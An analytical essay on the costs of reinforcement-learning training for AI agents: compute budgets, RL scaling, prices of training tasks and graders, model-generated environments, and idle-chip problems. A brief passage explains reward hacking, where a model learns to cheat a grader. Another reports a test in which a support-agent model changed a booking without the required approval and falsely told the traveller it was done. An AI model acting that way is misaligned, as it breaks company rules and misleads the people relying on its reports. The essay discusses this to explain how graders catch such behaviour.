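Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense covers both developing models and serving customers. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic's gross margin is 85 per cent counting only the cost of serving customers, and 41 per cent counting all computing. On these rough figures, Anthropic spends $59 of every $100 of revenue on computing. About $15 of that goes on serving paying customers, and the other $44, about three quarters of the computing bill, goes on other uses.

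This subtraction is crude. 许 cautions that the two margins are defined differently and aren't interchangeable. The serving margin is also uncertain. R&D World reports that SemiAnalysis estimated in May that it had risen from 38 per cent to more than 70, and later put only one model, Opus 4.8, above 85. At a margin of 70 per cent, serving takes $30 of the $59 and everything else takes $29, or about half.

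Half to three quarters of the third-quarter bill is roughly $5 billion to $7 billion. For the whole of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers, which comes to about $1 billion of research compute a quarter. Research computing has therefore grown perhaps five- to sevenfold compared with the average quarter of 2025. The total grew almost sixfold over the same period, so research has roughly kept pace with it. (Some of the remainder must be free use, idle capacity and the premium on short-term chips, so the true research figure is probably towards the lower end.)

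The split at OpenAI in 2024 was similar. Epoch AI cites press reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers, and $1 billion for research compute that the company was writing off over several years. About two thirds of the total went to developing models. The true share was probably higher, because spreading out the research cost makes the current year's spending look smaller.

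So the growth in the companies' bills can't all come from having more customers. But research compute covers much more than training. As the first section explained, final training runs take up only a minority of it, and researchers now use a lot of computing to run agents that help with their work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that the cost of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Research compute can therefore rise fivefold while the cost of any one training run rises much less.

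### How RL's share grew

RL was at first a very small part of the cost of a model. In January 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on it, and that increasing spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Companies were already working to increase that spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, four months after o1, its first full reasoning model, and reported that o3 had used ten times as much training compute as o1. Epoch AI argues that this figure almost certainly covers RL compute alone. OpenAI's chart for the comparison includes an early version of o1 with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which still scored around 25 per cent on AIME, a difficult US school maths competition. If that were all the compute used to train it, the model could hardly have answered any of the questions.

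In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long RL compute could keep growing tenfold every four months. The largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If the best reasoning models had used about as much RL compute as Epoch AI estimated for DeepSeek-R1, 6 × 10²³ FLOP, that was around 170 times less than the largest runs. At that growth rate, RL would close the gap in about nine months. Epoch AI therefore expected RL compute to reach the limit set by overall training compute by 2026, and then to grow only as fast as that total, about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's later disclosure showed that the R1 estimate was four to five times too high, but at the same growth rate, the correction delays reaching the limit by less than three months.

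xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seems to have arrived early. When it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported roughly ten times as much RL compute as for the reasoning version of Grok 3, and its chart put RL about level with pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord, who studied these disclosures that October, thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

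Public evidence since then is thin. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that post-training for its V3.2 model had cost more than 10 per cent as much as pretraining, up from about 5 per cent for R1 but still far below xAI's level. The leading American companies probably now spend at least as much on RL as on pretraining for some models, but none of the figures above proves it.

The meeting point matters because it changes the cost of the next increase in RL. The table shows how the total changes when a company multiplies RL by ten and keeps pretraining the same.

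| RL compute as a share of pretraining compute | Total, with pretraining as 1 | Increase from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |

Raising spending on reinforcement learning (RL) from 1 to 10 per cent of the cost of the rest of training adds only 9 per cent to the total, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 per cent multiplies the total by 5.5. Companies got several years' worth of improvement in RL almost for free, and anyone who extrapolates from early 2025 costs will badly underestimate the cost of the next improvement.

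### Why agents make RL dearer

Agents raise the cost of RL in three ways, and the effects multiply.

First, attempts are longer. Suppose an agent takes 50 turns to fix a bug, and each turn adds 2,000 tokens of commands, file contents and reasoning. By the end, the history is 100,000 tokens long. If the model reread the whole history at every turn, it would process about 2.5 million tokens in total. Training software avoids most of this by storing intermediate results, but those results fill the chips' memory, and each new token still takes more computation than the last because the model relates it to everything before it.

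Agents also spend time waiting for their commands to finish. Fifty commands at 20 seconds each add almost 17 minutes to an attempt. The chips can work on other attempts in the meantime, but they must either hold the paused attempt in memory or rebuild it later. In the simplest arrangement, the model can't be updated until the slowest attempt has finished, so one long test suite can hold up hundreds of chips. Asynchronous RL, in which some chips generate attempts while others update the model, removes much of this delay, but the model then learns partly from attempts by a slightly older version of itself.

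The last effect arises because the model gets only one score per attempt, so it learns almost nothing when every attempt fails. If the model solves a task 2 per cent of the time and tries it 16 times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28 per cent. In the other 72 per cent of cases, the computing for all 16 attempts is largely wasted. In pretraining, by contrast, the model gets a correction on every token it predicts.

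Progress in chips and software offsets part of this cost. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work, which helps with training as well as serving customers. But a company that makes its training attempts ten times longer in the same year still pays several times more for each attempt.

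### Does more RL still buy much?

Ord accepts that RL has helped a great deal so far but argues that it scales very badly. He estimates that a company needs about 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the improvement from 100 times as much inference compute, which is the computing used to run the finished model. If that is right, the leading companies are close to the limit of the improvement they can get from RL at a reasonable price.

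The argument starts from two charts OpenAI published with o1. Both plot AIME scores against compute, and each step to the right multiplies the compute. Letting the model think for 100 times as long raised its score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while giving it 100 times as much RL raised its score from about 33 to 66 per cent. The second line is roughly half as steep, so going from 20 to 80 per cent with RL would take twice as many tenfold increases, or 10,000 times as much RL. The chart for o3 fits this quite well, with scores on another version of the competition rising from about 26 to 88 per cent across a 10,000-fold increase in RL.

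In general, matching the gain from an increase in inference takes the square of that increase in RL. Tenfold more RL should therefore help about as much as tripling inference, and Ord finds this ratio when he compares o1 with o3 on several other tests. Comparing o3 with GPT-5 gives a similar result, assuming GPT-5 used ten times as much RL as o3.

Ord then extends the rule to pretraining. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier research suggests that matching the gain from such a jump takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Under the rule, RL compute has to grow by the square of that, or about a million times. Ord estimates that companies have already increased RL by about that much once, which at most doubled the cost of training because RL started so small. A second such increase would multiply the total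 cost by about a million.

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the data are thin, and I think that's right. The exchange rate is based mostly on one company's charts of results from one maths competition, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the original two charts. Scores between 0 and 100 per cent also flatten near both ends, so a slope measured on one part of the curve may not hold on another. The final step, from inference to pretraining, multiplies one rough estimate by another, so I would not plan a budget around the resulting factor of a million.

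Critics have also questioned whether RL and inference are substitutes. A weaker model that thinks for 100 times as long eventually stops improving, and RL may raise the level at which that happens. If so, RL produces abilities that no amount of extra thinking would have, and measuring it by the amount of inference it replaces misses its main benefit. Ord replies that most of the gain still depends on longer thinking, which the company has to pay for every time somebody uses the model. That was a fair description of the first reasoning models, but it looks weaker now that newer models can reach the same score with far fewer tokens, as the FrontierMath comparison showed.

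Even at Ord's exchange rate, a company with enough customers has good reason to buy more RL. On the estimates above, Anthropic spends between $10 billion and $20 billion a year on serving customers. If ten times as much RL let its models reach the same quality with a third of the thinking, and its costs fell in proportion, it would save roughly $7 billion to $14 billion a year. That would justify raising the cost of an RL run from $500 million to $5 billion, but not from $5 billion to $50 billion. These figures are illustrative, but the savings grow with use, so a company can sensibly spend more on training as use of its models grows, even when RL scales poorly.

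### An earlier case: Meta's Llama models

Leading companies' post-training costs have risen before. In early 2025, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, estimated that Meta had spent well under $1 million on post-training its first open-weight Llama models in early 2023, about $10 million to $20 million on Llama 2 a few months later, and more than $50 million on Llama 3.1 in mid-2024.

OpenAI described the basic method publicly in 2022. A developer collects examples of good answers, asks people which of two answers they prefer, and trains the model towards the preferred kind. The first Llama had only a light version of the first step. For Llama 2, Meta collected more than a million human comparisons, and by Llama 3.1 it had around 200 people working on post-training. Public knowledge of the method made it easier for others to start, but Meta still spent far more with each generation.

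The precedent is suggestive but limited. Lambert's figures are an outsider's rough estimates, and the models also grew, from 70 billion parameters for the largest Llama 2 to 405 billion for the largest Llama 3.1. Much of the money paid for people and their judgements, while RL for agents relies more on computing. A company can buy automatic grading much faster than it can hire and train 200 specialists, so spending on agents may rise faster than Llama's did.

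### How long can spending grow this fast?

Revenue has so far grown fast enough to support the spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Anthropic's computing costs fell from 1.7 times its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 to 57 per cent of revenue in the same months of 2026. The ratio worsened in the third quarter, when revenue rose by 47 per cent and computing costs by about 78 per cent, partly because of the expensive short-term capacity.

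The supply of chips is a firmer limit. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending has grown faster than that. They can keep this up for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing probably still goes to other uses. Once they can no longer increase their share, their computing power can grow only as fast as the chip supply. Investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that making chip production grow much faster would require dramatic economic changes.

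Companies also have to divide their chips between research and serving customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to be growing about tenfold. A shortage would raise the price of renting chips, and a company would give up more revenue for every chip it kept for training.

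If annual growth in spending fell from threefold to 1.5-fold while efficiency still rose fourfold, effective compute would grow sixfold a year instead of twelvefold. The best agents would keep improving, but more slowly, and their developers would still spend more each year to train them.

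## Are training tasks and graders getting cheaper?

Simple training tasks are getting much cheaper because language models can now write them for a few dollars or less. Tasks that teach something new to the best models still take skilled people hours or days to make, and there is no good evidence that their price has fallen. The cheaper simple tasks help companies that are catching up much more than they help the leaders.

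### What buyers pay

Most purchases fall within the range of $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain reported. Especially complex software engineering tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare.

Environments cost extra when they imitate commercial software. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a copy of an ordinary website, such as a food-delivery service, costs about $20,000. A faithful copy of a complex product like Slack, the workplace chat program, can cost around $300,000, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees. One copy may support hundreds of tasks. With 200 tasks, the website copy adds $100 to the cost of each task and the Slack copy adds $1,500. A coding environment is fairly cheap to set up but often holds only one task.

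A product sold exclusively to one buyer costs four to five times as much as one the supplier can also sell to others. That makes sense if a typical supplier could otherwise find four or five buyers. A $500 task and a $2,000 task may therefore be equally good, with the buyer of the second paying more only to keep it from competitors.

These prices date from around January 2026. Newer ones come from Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a talk transcript from around the middle of 2026. The speaker, Brendan Foody, is chief executive of Mercor, which hires experts to build tasks for AI companies. He gave a range of $50 to $10,000 per task and used $2,000 as an example price for legal work. A task that takes an expert ten hours to make, at $150 an hour, costs Mercor $1,500 before it adds a margin. The January range fits inside Foody's, so we can't tell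 from the two ranges whether the average price rose or fell.

Foody said that some leading labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, those would cost $100 million, though an order that large probably includes many cheaper tasks. Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours for all its customers combined in the second quarter. At $150 an hour, that labour comes to $375 million.

Estimates for individual labs vary more. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic actually spends tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and projects three- to fivefold growth into 2026. Fivefold growth from $50 million would bring spending to $250 million, a quarter of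 $1 billion. Either amount is much less than Anthropic's spending on research computing, which was very roughly $5 billion to $7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### Why a useful task takes so much work

Since a model learns only from tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, the supplier has to run a current model on each task many times to check its difficulty. If the model succeeds 2 per cent of the time, there is a 27 per cent chance that 64 attempts will all fail. A task that the model never solves might be very hard, or it might be impossible because of a missing file. To find out which, somebody has to try to solve it without seeing the answer.

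A collection needs tasks with a range of pass rates. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks that the model never solves with others that it solves 5 or 30 per cent of the time, so that the hardest become learnable as training goes on. The supplier therefore needs people who can judge which tasks are hard for the latest models, and their judgement goes out of date with every new model.

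Graders take even more work. Mechanize, a company that sells coding tasks to AI labs, says one engineer spends about a week on a task, mostly checking its quality, because the first version of a grader is very rarely good enough. Some graders fail because they require a particular name for a web parameter that the model could not have known. In another kind of failure, the instructions say to put the finished work on the project's main branch. The model makes its own copy of the project and uses that copy's main branch, but the grader checks only the original and gives the work a zero.

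Automatic tests give consistent scores, but the instructions must specify every detail the tests depend on. A language model can judge a wider range of solutions, but it may score the same work differently on different days. Mechanize combines the two and adjusts the mix until the grading is fair. Its job advert *AI Trainer / RL Task Designer* offers $300,000 a year for this work, or about $6,000 a week, excluding the costs of computing, review and office space.

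Reward hacking adds to the cost of tasks and graders because a grader that accepts cheating does more harm than one that rejects good work. Suppose three of 64 attempts solve a task honestly and a fourth gets the same score by cheating. Training makes both the honest solutions and the cheat more likely. If cheating is easier, it will soon account for most of the model's successes. The supplier has to look for such cheats, fix the grader so that it rejects them, and run the model again to check for new ones.

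A grader can easily miss a broken rule, as an example from Microsoft shows. In *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a traveller asks a support agent to change a hotel booking, which company policy allows only after a manager approves. In 15 of 20 attempts, an open-weight model changed the room without approval and told the traveller that everything was done. A grader that checked only the new room type would have rewarded all 15. Microsoft's system also checks the records the agent leaves. After 50 RL updates on other tasks, the model left the booking unchanged in all 20 attempts. Of 507 test tasks, the number it passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107.

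The same check was used for both testing and training, which saves money, but someone still had to write down the company's policies precisely enough for software to apply them.

Hiring more people does not solve the problem quickly. One founder told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage, and that the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while producing more tasks. For instance, contractors may have a language model do the work, so suppliers have to check the contractors as well as the tasks.

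### Mechanize's case for expensive tasks

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that labs should pay more for each task as they spend more on computing. They write for Mechanize, which profits if labs agree. Their calculation starts with one attempt at a task:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens = $7.50

If one run makes 64 attempts at the task, as in DeepSeek-R1's training, those attempts cost $480. If the lab uses the task in five runs, including experimental and final ones, the total is $2,400.

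The $15 per million tokens was the price customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4, and the 500,000 tokens per attempt was a forecast. In August 2025, Mechanize was seeing about 100,000 tokens per attempt on the most advanced tasks, and Epoch AI had found that attempts were growing fivefold in length each year. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, five runs cost $480, which explains why Erdil and colleagues thought it was already inefficient to pay much less than $500 for a task.

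The more a lab spends on computing for each task, the more it can justify paying for a better task. Suppose a lab can choose between a $100 task and a better one at $1,000. If each uses $2,400 of computing, the totals are $2,500 and $3,400, so the better task is worth buying if the model learns at least 36 per cent more from it. If each uses only $50 of computing, the totals are $150 and $1,050, and the model would have to learn seven times as much from the better task.

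Erdil and colleagues go further and predict that spending per task on data and on computing will rise in proportion. That doesn't follow from the example, because a $1,000 task might already be so good that another $1,000 of labour would barely improve it. Quality does become more valuable as computing costs rise, but how much a lab should pay for it depends on how much better an expensive task is.

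The main objection to Mechanize's estimate is that an attempt costs much less than $7.50. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that a long attempt costs $0.10 to $1 and that each task takes 100 to 1,000 attempts, for a total of $10 to $1,000 of computing. Mechanize's five runs of 64 attempts make 320, which is within that range, so the two estimates differ almost entirely on the price of one attempt. That price could be lower than $7.50 because labs train on many shorter tasks and because the price customers pay includes a profit. Mechanize's $2,400 would fall to between $360 and $720 at the margins of 70 to 85 per cent that SemiAnalysis has estimated for Anthropic's service to customers.

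Erdil and colleagues used the customer price because a chip used for training can't also serve paying customers. That price is reasonable when customers are waiting for capacity, as they have been for much of 2026, but it would overstate the cost for a lab with idle chips.

A reader of the Redwood Research post argued that $10 to $1,000 was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred. The reader assumed 10,000 attempts (100 updates with about 100 attempts each), but that is the total for a whole run, which normally spreads its attempts over many tasks.

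According to Foody's talk, Mercor spent about $500,000 on computing to train GLM 4.7, an open-weight model, on 1,800 office and legal tasks. The model's success rate on corporate law rose from 4.7 to 26.6 per cent. The computing cost about $278 per task, which is a little over half of Mechanize's figure for one run and well within Redwood Research's range.

At Foody's example price of $2,000, the same 1,800 tasks would cost $3.6 million, seven times as much as the computing. A company that trains only once on its own custom tasks could spend far more on the tasks than on computing. A leading lab can use each task in many runs, which lowers the cost of tasks relative to computing.

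### What happened to the prediction

In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year labs would prefer quality to quantity and pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. Their price estimate was right for the best tasks but probably too high for typical ones. By mid-2026 Mercor was selling some tasks for up to $10,000, and a week of labour at Mechanize implies a price above $6,000 per task unless it sells the same task several times. But Mercor also sold tasks for $50, and a lab that buys 50,000 tasks a month still wants quantity.

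Longer tasks could push prices up further. Foody told the Sequoia Capital audience that agents will soon need tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. If an expert has to do the work once to write a reliable grader, the labour for a 100-hour task costs $15,000 at $150 an hour. Models will do part of that work, so the real figure should be lower, but they would have to cut the cost by about 87% to bring it back to $2,000.

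### Tasks that models write

The best reason to expect lower prices is that models can write the environment, the instructions and the grader. Early versions of this method relied on public code. SWE-rebench, a collection that Kourabi and Patel describe, started with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. A model worked out how to install each project, and software checked that the tests failed before the human programmer's fix and passed after it. This left 21,336 usable tasks, fewer than 5 per cent of the proposed changes. SWE-smith, another collection, avoids this shortage by using software and language models to add bugs to working code.

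More recent projects build whole environments. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) generates them from a short description, such as a request for ten email tasks of medium difficulty. *SCALECUA* (2026) writes tasks for agents that operate a computer, and *AutoGym* (2026) can build a cloud-computing account and generate questions about it. *CrossEnv* (2026) joins existing environments so that one task can span several. Their reported costs are tiny compared with the cost of human experts.

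| Project | Date | Output | Reported cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ClawEnvKit* | April 2026 | 1,040 environments | $80, or about $0.08 each | Payments for the model that wrote them |
| *SCALECUA* | July 2026 | Tasks with graders | $0.93 to $1.01 each | Writing and automatic checks, per accepted task |
| *AutoGym* | September 2026 | Tasks with graders | $2 to $8 each | Generation, without the one-time human review |
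| *CrossEnv* | November 2026 | 51,566 candidate tasks | About 4,000 tokens each | Building the environments, without writing or accepting the tasks |

*AutoGym* claims a hundredfold saving over experts, whose work it prices at $500 to $1,000 per task. But it also estimates that an expert needs 1 to 1.5 hours per task. At Mercor's rate of $150 an hour, one expert would cost $150 to $225, so the saving would be more like 20- to 110-fold, which is still very large if the tasks are as good as the experts'.

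The weak point is the standard for a good task. In *SCALECUA*, 94.5 per cent of the generated graders could be executed, but a grader can run without errors and still reward the wrong result. Meeting even this modest standard depended heavily on automatic reviewers. Removing the language model that judges the graders lowered the share that could be executed by 32.2 per cent, and removing the agent that repairs them lowered it by 16.4 per cent.

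*CrossEnv* ran more checks, and every reference solution in a sample of 100 finished tasks earned full marks. In the cases it tested, leaving out a necessary step prevented a full score, while harmless changes in the order of steps did not. These are good checks, but the sample came from tasks that had passed selection, so it can't show how many of the 51,566 candidates were usable.

*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) generated tasks in which an agent tries to improve a machine-learning program. It began with 1,000 topics, found valid data for 914 and ended with 555 verified tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 then attempted each task up to 256 times. It beat the starting program at least once on 360 tasks and never produced a valid solution on 72. For a model like GPT-5, the 1,000 topics therefore yielded at most 360 tasks with any success to learn from, and some of those may be too easy. The other 195 might be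 useful for a stronger model, or they might be faulty.

Trial attempts can also cost much more than writing the task. At $0.10 each, 256 attempts cost $25.60, several times the highest *AutoGym* figure. A lab could run fewer, but it would then know less about how difficult the task is.

*Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller collection with stricter checks. Open-weight models generated fictional people and filled simulated computers with several days of their files, messages and shopping. The models then wrote tasks that required an agent to use websites, online services and a terminal together. Agents attempted each task six times, including three times with hints to help show whether the task was possible. A test program, a language model and an agent that inspected the computer all had to agree on the result of every attempt. The checks also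 included giving judges deliberately false feedback to test how easily their verdicts changed.

This produced 341 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest public models, solved only about 60 per cent. Models can evidently write tasks that are difficult for a stronger model. One likely reason is that the writer builds the files and databases itself, so it already has the answer that the other model must find. Training on the tasks improved two much smaller models on all eight outside benchmarks. Wang and colleagues did not train a leading model on them, so their results are stronger evidence that the tasks can help weaker models catch up than that they can improve the best models.

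Foody argues that models will struggle to produce training tasks and graders for the most capable models. When a model writes marking criteria for its own mistakes on a slide deck or a legal memo, it may get half the criteria wrong, and Foody calls that much noise "unworkable" for training. A weaker model can still learn from tasks that a stronger one writes, and code is sometimes an exception because tests can check it. Foody has a commercial interest in this argument, since Mercor sells the human labour that automatic generation would replace. But his explanation fits the experiments, in which automatic generation works best where software can check the answer or where the model being trained is weaker than the best one available.

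These limits could change. Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) turns task writing into a game between two agents to make its collection of tasks more varied and harder over time. But automatic checks are better at finding broken tasks than uninformative ones, and a model may learn little more from ten thousand correct tasks than from one thousand if they are all alike. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that methods for checking correctness are well established, but that researchers have done much less on measuring variety, complexity and realism.

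### Reuse, sharing and in-house production

Companies can also save money by reusing tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites and can reuse them for each new model. OpenAI also uses records of old attempts in other stages of training. A $20,000 website used for five generations of models costs $4,000 per generation, as long as each generation can still learn from it.

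Smaller companies can use public collections of tasks at no charge. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* puts more than 365,000 tasks in software engineering, terminal use and web research from 23 collections behind a common interface. This saves engineering time because each collection previously had its own software and grading scripts. Mercor has invested hundreds of millions of dollars in ready-made data that it sells to several customers, mostly newer labs that don't want to build everything themselves.

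Large buyers are also putting pressure on suppliers. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, partly to turn their product into a commodity and push prices down. OpenAI is building its own team of human experts, which would let it avoid paying suppliers' margins. Stephanie Palazzolo, writing for The Information, thinks the suppliers have no lasting advantage over one another, though some have quickly reached $10 million in annual revenue.

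In *Don't build an RL environment startup*, the blogger andersonbcdefg expects the value of any one environment to fall towards zero. Once models have a skill, they can produce unlimited cheap examples of it. Free collections of environments also force commercial suppliers to offer something better. Buyers then want environments for skills that models still lack. The blogger's example is a move from an environment for ordering food on a website to a realistic heart surgery simulator, which would be far harder to build.

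Old tasks could get cheaper while the leading labs' total spending on tasks keeps rising. A company that wants to train an agent to fix ordinary bugs can download thousands of tasks today. But a lab whose model already fixes those bugs gains almost nothing from training on them and has to pay for harder tasks, perhaps at four or five times the normal price if it also wants to keep them from its rivals.

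## How much engineering and experimentation is needed, and can it be bought?

A firm can now download or rent most of the engineering that RL needs, but it still has to pay for its own experiments and for people who notice when a run is going wrong. Starting an RL run is now much easier than running one efficiently. In mid-2026, when experienced engineers tried free software on large coding runs, the chips that update the model were idle 30 to 74 per cent of the time. AI agents now do part of the engineering, but they do poorly at some of the work that most limits RL.

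### What comes before the final run

The table below breaks down research compute at the three companies that Denain and Wu examined. Its last two columns follow from their figures.

| Company and spending period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs | Other research compute per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $9.40 |
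| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $3.40 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $7.10 |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their share prospectuses. For the final runs, Denain and Wu estimated the number of operations used to train each released model and converted it to dollars. They didn't know the exact chip prices or utilisation, so they ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values, mostly between $1.50 and $3 per GPU-hour and between 15 and 35 per cent utilisation for pretraining. They also matched each spending period with models released a quarter later, because a company pays for computing months before releasing a model.

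The share of MiniMax's research compute that went to final training runs depends heavily on one product, the video generator Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Removing the Hailuo family's final runs lowers the share to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 6.4 to 23.5, but this is too low because the total still includes Hailuo's experiments. Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. If it also used a third of the research compute, final runs would account for about 18 per cent of the remaining compute.

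The assumed utilisation for RL is even less certain. Denain and Wu put it at 5 to 20 per cent in their main text but 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. The discrepancy probably makes little difference to the 2025 totals, because the $534,700 that MiniMax disclosed for M1's RL was less than 2 per cent of its estimated spending on final runs. It would matter a lot for a company that spends as much on RL as on pretraining.

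These are also shares of spending, not of computing done. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If OpenAI's other work used chips half as efficiently as its final runs, the final runs would have done about 18 per cent of the computing for 10 per cent of the spending.

Denain and Wu used the shares to test their argument that followers can skip much of the search for what works, in which case final runs should take a larger share of a follower's budget. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, as they predicted, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. The test is weak evidence because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are wide. MiniMax's higher share may also be mostly due to Hailuo.

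One possible reason for Z.ai's low share is that a follower can learn only some of what it needs from publications. Z.ai can learn from a paper that a training objective works, but it has to test for itself whether that objective works with its own base model, tasks and software. A follower may also spend what it saves on trying new ideas.

Z.ai spent about $190 million on research compute outside its final runs, while OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion, or 24 times as much. Z.ai wasn't matching OpenAI's best models at the time, so not all of the difference is money saved by following a leader. Estimating a follower's costs properly would mean choosing one ability of a leading model and adding up everything a rival spent before reaching it, including on failed attempts.

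### Chips cost more than the people who run them

Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending implies that for every $1 spent on staff in 2025, MiniMax spent about $3 on research compute, Z.ai about $2.50 and Anthropic at least $1.40. Based on the rough estimates given earlier, Anthropic was probably spending $3 to $4 on research compute for every $1 on staff by the third quarter of 2026. The staff figures all include people who do no research.

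Good engineers are worth a lot to a company with costs like these. If MiniMax's engineers had gotten the same results with a third less computing, the company would have saved about as much as it spent on its entire staff. RL offers many opportunities for savings of that size.

### Why RL leaves chips idle

Asynchronous RL removes only part of the waiting. Suppose generating a batch of rollouts takes ten minutes and updating the model takes five. If the generating and updating chips take turns, each cycle lasts 15 minutes. If they work at the same time, a new batch arrives every ten minutes, which cuts training time by a third. But the updating chips still sit idle for half of each cycle, waiting for rollouts.

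In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) measured this waiting in several runs on coding tasks and found every run short of rollouts. They write for SemiAnalysis and had help from the makers of some of the software and services they tried.

| Model | Chips updating and generating | Time the updating chips waited | Notable problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 64 and 192 H200s | 30% | Rollouts varied greatly in length |
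| GLM-5 | 128 and 128 H200s | 74% | Most of the tasks were too easy |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 32 to 48 and 24 GB300s | 30 to 60% | Sandboxes failed at large scale |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 32 and 64 H200s | 60% | Resumed rollouts had out-of-date files |

In the first run, the chips updating the model could process 2.75 rollouts a second, but the chips generating rollouts delivered only 1.95, even though there were three times as many of them. Each batch needed 512 rollouts. To avoid waiting for the slowest, the software started more than it needed and, once it had enough, discarded any that had failed or were unfinished. It discarded 60 per cent of the rollouts it started. Starting extra rollouts keeps the updating chips busier, but the model may learn less about tasks that need long solutions, since long rollouts are the most likely to be cut off.

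About 40 per cent more generating chips would have balanced that run, but the right balance changes as the model learns. During the GLM-5 run, the average number of tool calls per rollout rose from 20 to 51, so each rollout took longer and a split that suited the first day would have been wrong later. The updating chips in the first run also reached only 10.5 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed, about a third of the 30 per cent that Epoch AI assumed when estimating a similar run.

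The GLM-5 run wasted the most, and better software alone wouldn't have fixed it. On average, the model solved 55 per cent of the problems on all 16 attempts. Those attempts gave it nothing to learn from, so the system filtered them out, and the chips that update the model ran short of data. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the idle chips cost about $6,800 a day and the whole set-up about $18,400 a day. The average score stayed flat. Testing the model on 100 of the problems beforehand, with 16 attempts each, would probably have shown that the tasks were too easy, and would have taken about as many rollouts as three batches.

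Sandboxes, the sealed-off computers in which agents run their commands, cause a different kind of trouble. Every rollout needs at least one. When the third run reached 960 simultaneous rollouts, some sandboxes failed while starting and others took an hour to start. The engineers cut the number of rollouts to 96, which was too few to work efficiently. They couldn't find the cause during training and needed help afterwards from Modal, the company that supplied the sandboxes. The cause was a limit on their Modal account, and large numbers of sandboxes ran reliably after Modal raised it.

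The fourth run handled slow rollouts differently, by saving unfinished ones and resuming them later, usually after the model had been updated. The new version then had to continue in a sandbox containing the old version's half-finished edits. If the rollout failed, training could penalise the new version for the old one's mistakes. Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the run's low success rate. They also couldn't restore a sandbox that failed while a rollout was paused, so they counted those rollouts as failures.

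In asynchronous RL, even uninterrupted rollouts can be out of date, so engineers limit how old a rollout may be. The limit was 16 updates in the first two runs. A higher limit lets the two groups of chips work more independently, but rollouts that are too old reduce how well the model learns.

### Keeping two copies of the model in step

The two groups of chips usually run different software, which can compute different probabilities for the same text from the same model. Developers often generate rollouts in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster, and update the model in 16-bit arithmetic, which is more exact. Suppose the generating software gives a word a probability of 0.50 and the updating software gives it 0.49. The difference is only 2 per cent, but if it recurred on 100 words in a row, the updating software's probability for the whole passage would be about seven times lower. Errors in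 both directions partly cancel, so real gaps are usually smaller. But the size of each RL adjustment depends partly on these probabilities, so a persistent gap can make training unstable. An engineer can reduce the gap by using matching arithmetic in both programs, which slows generation, or by correcting for the difference in the training formula.

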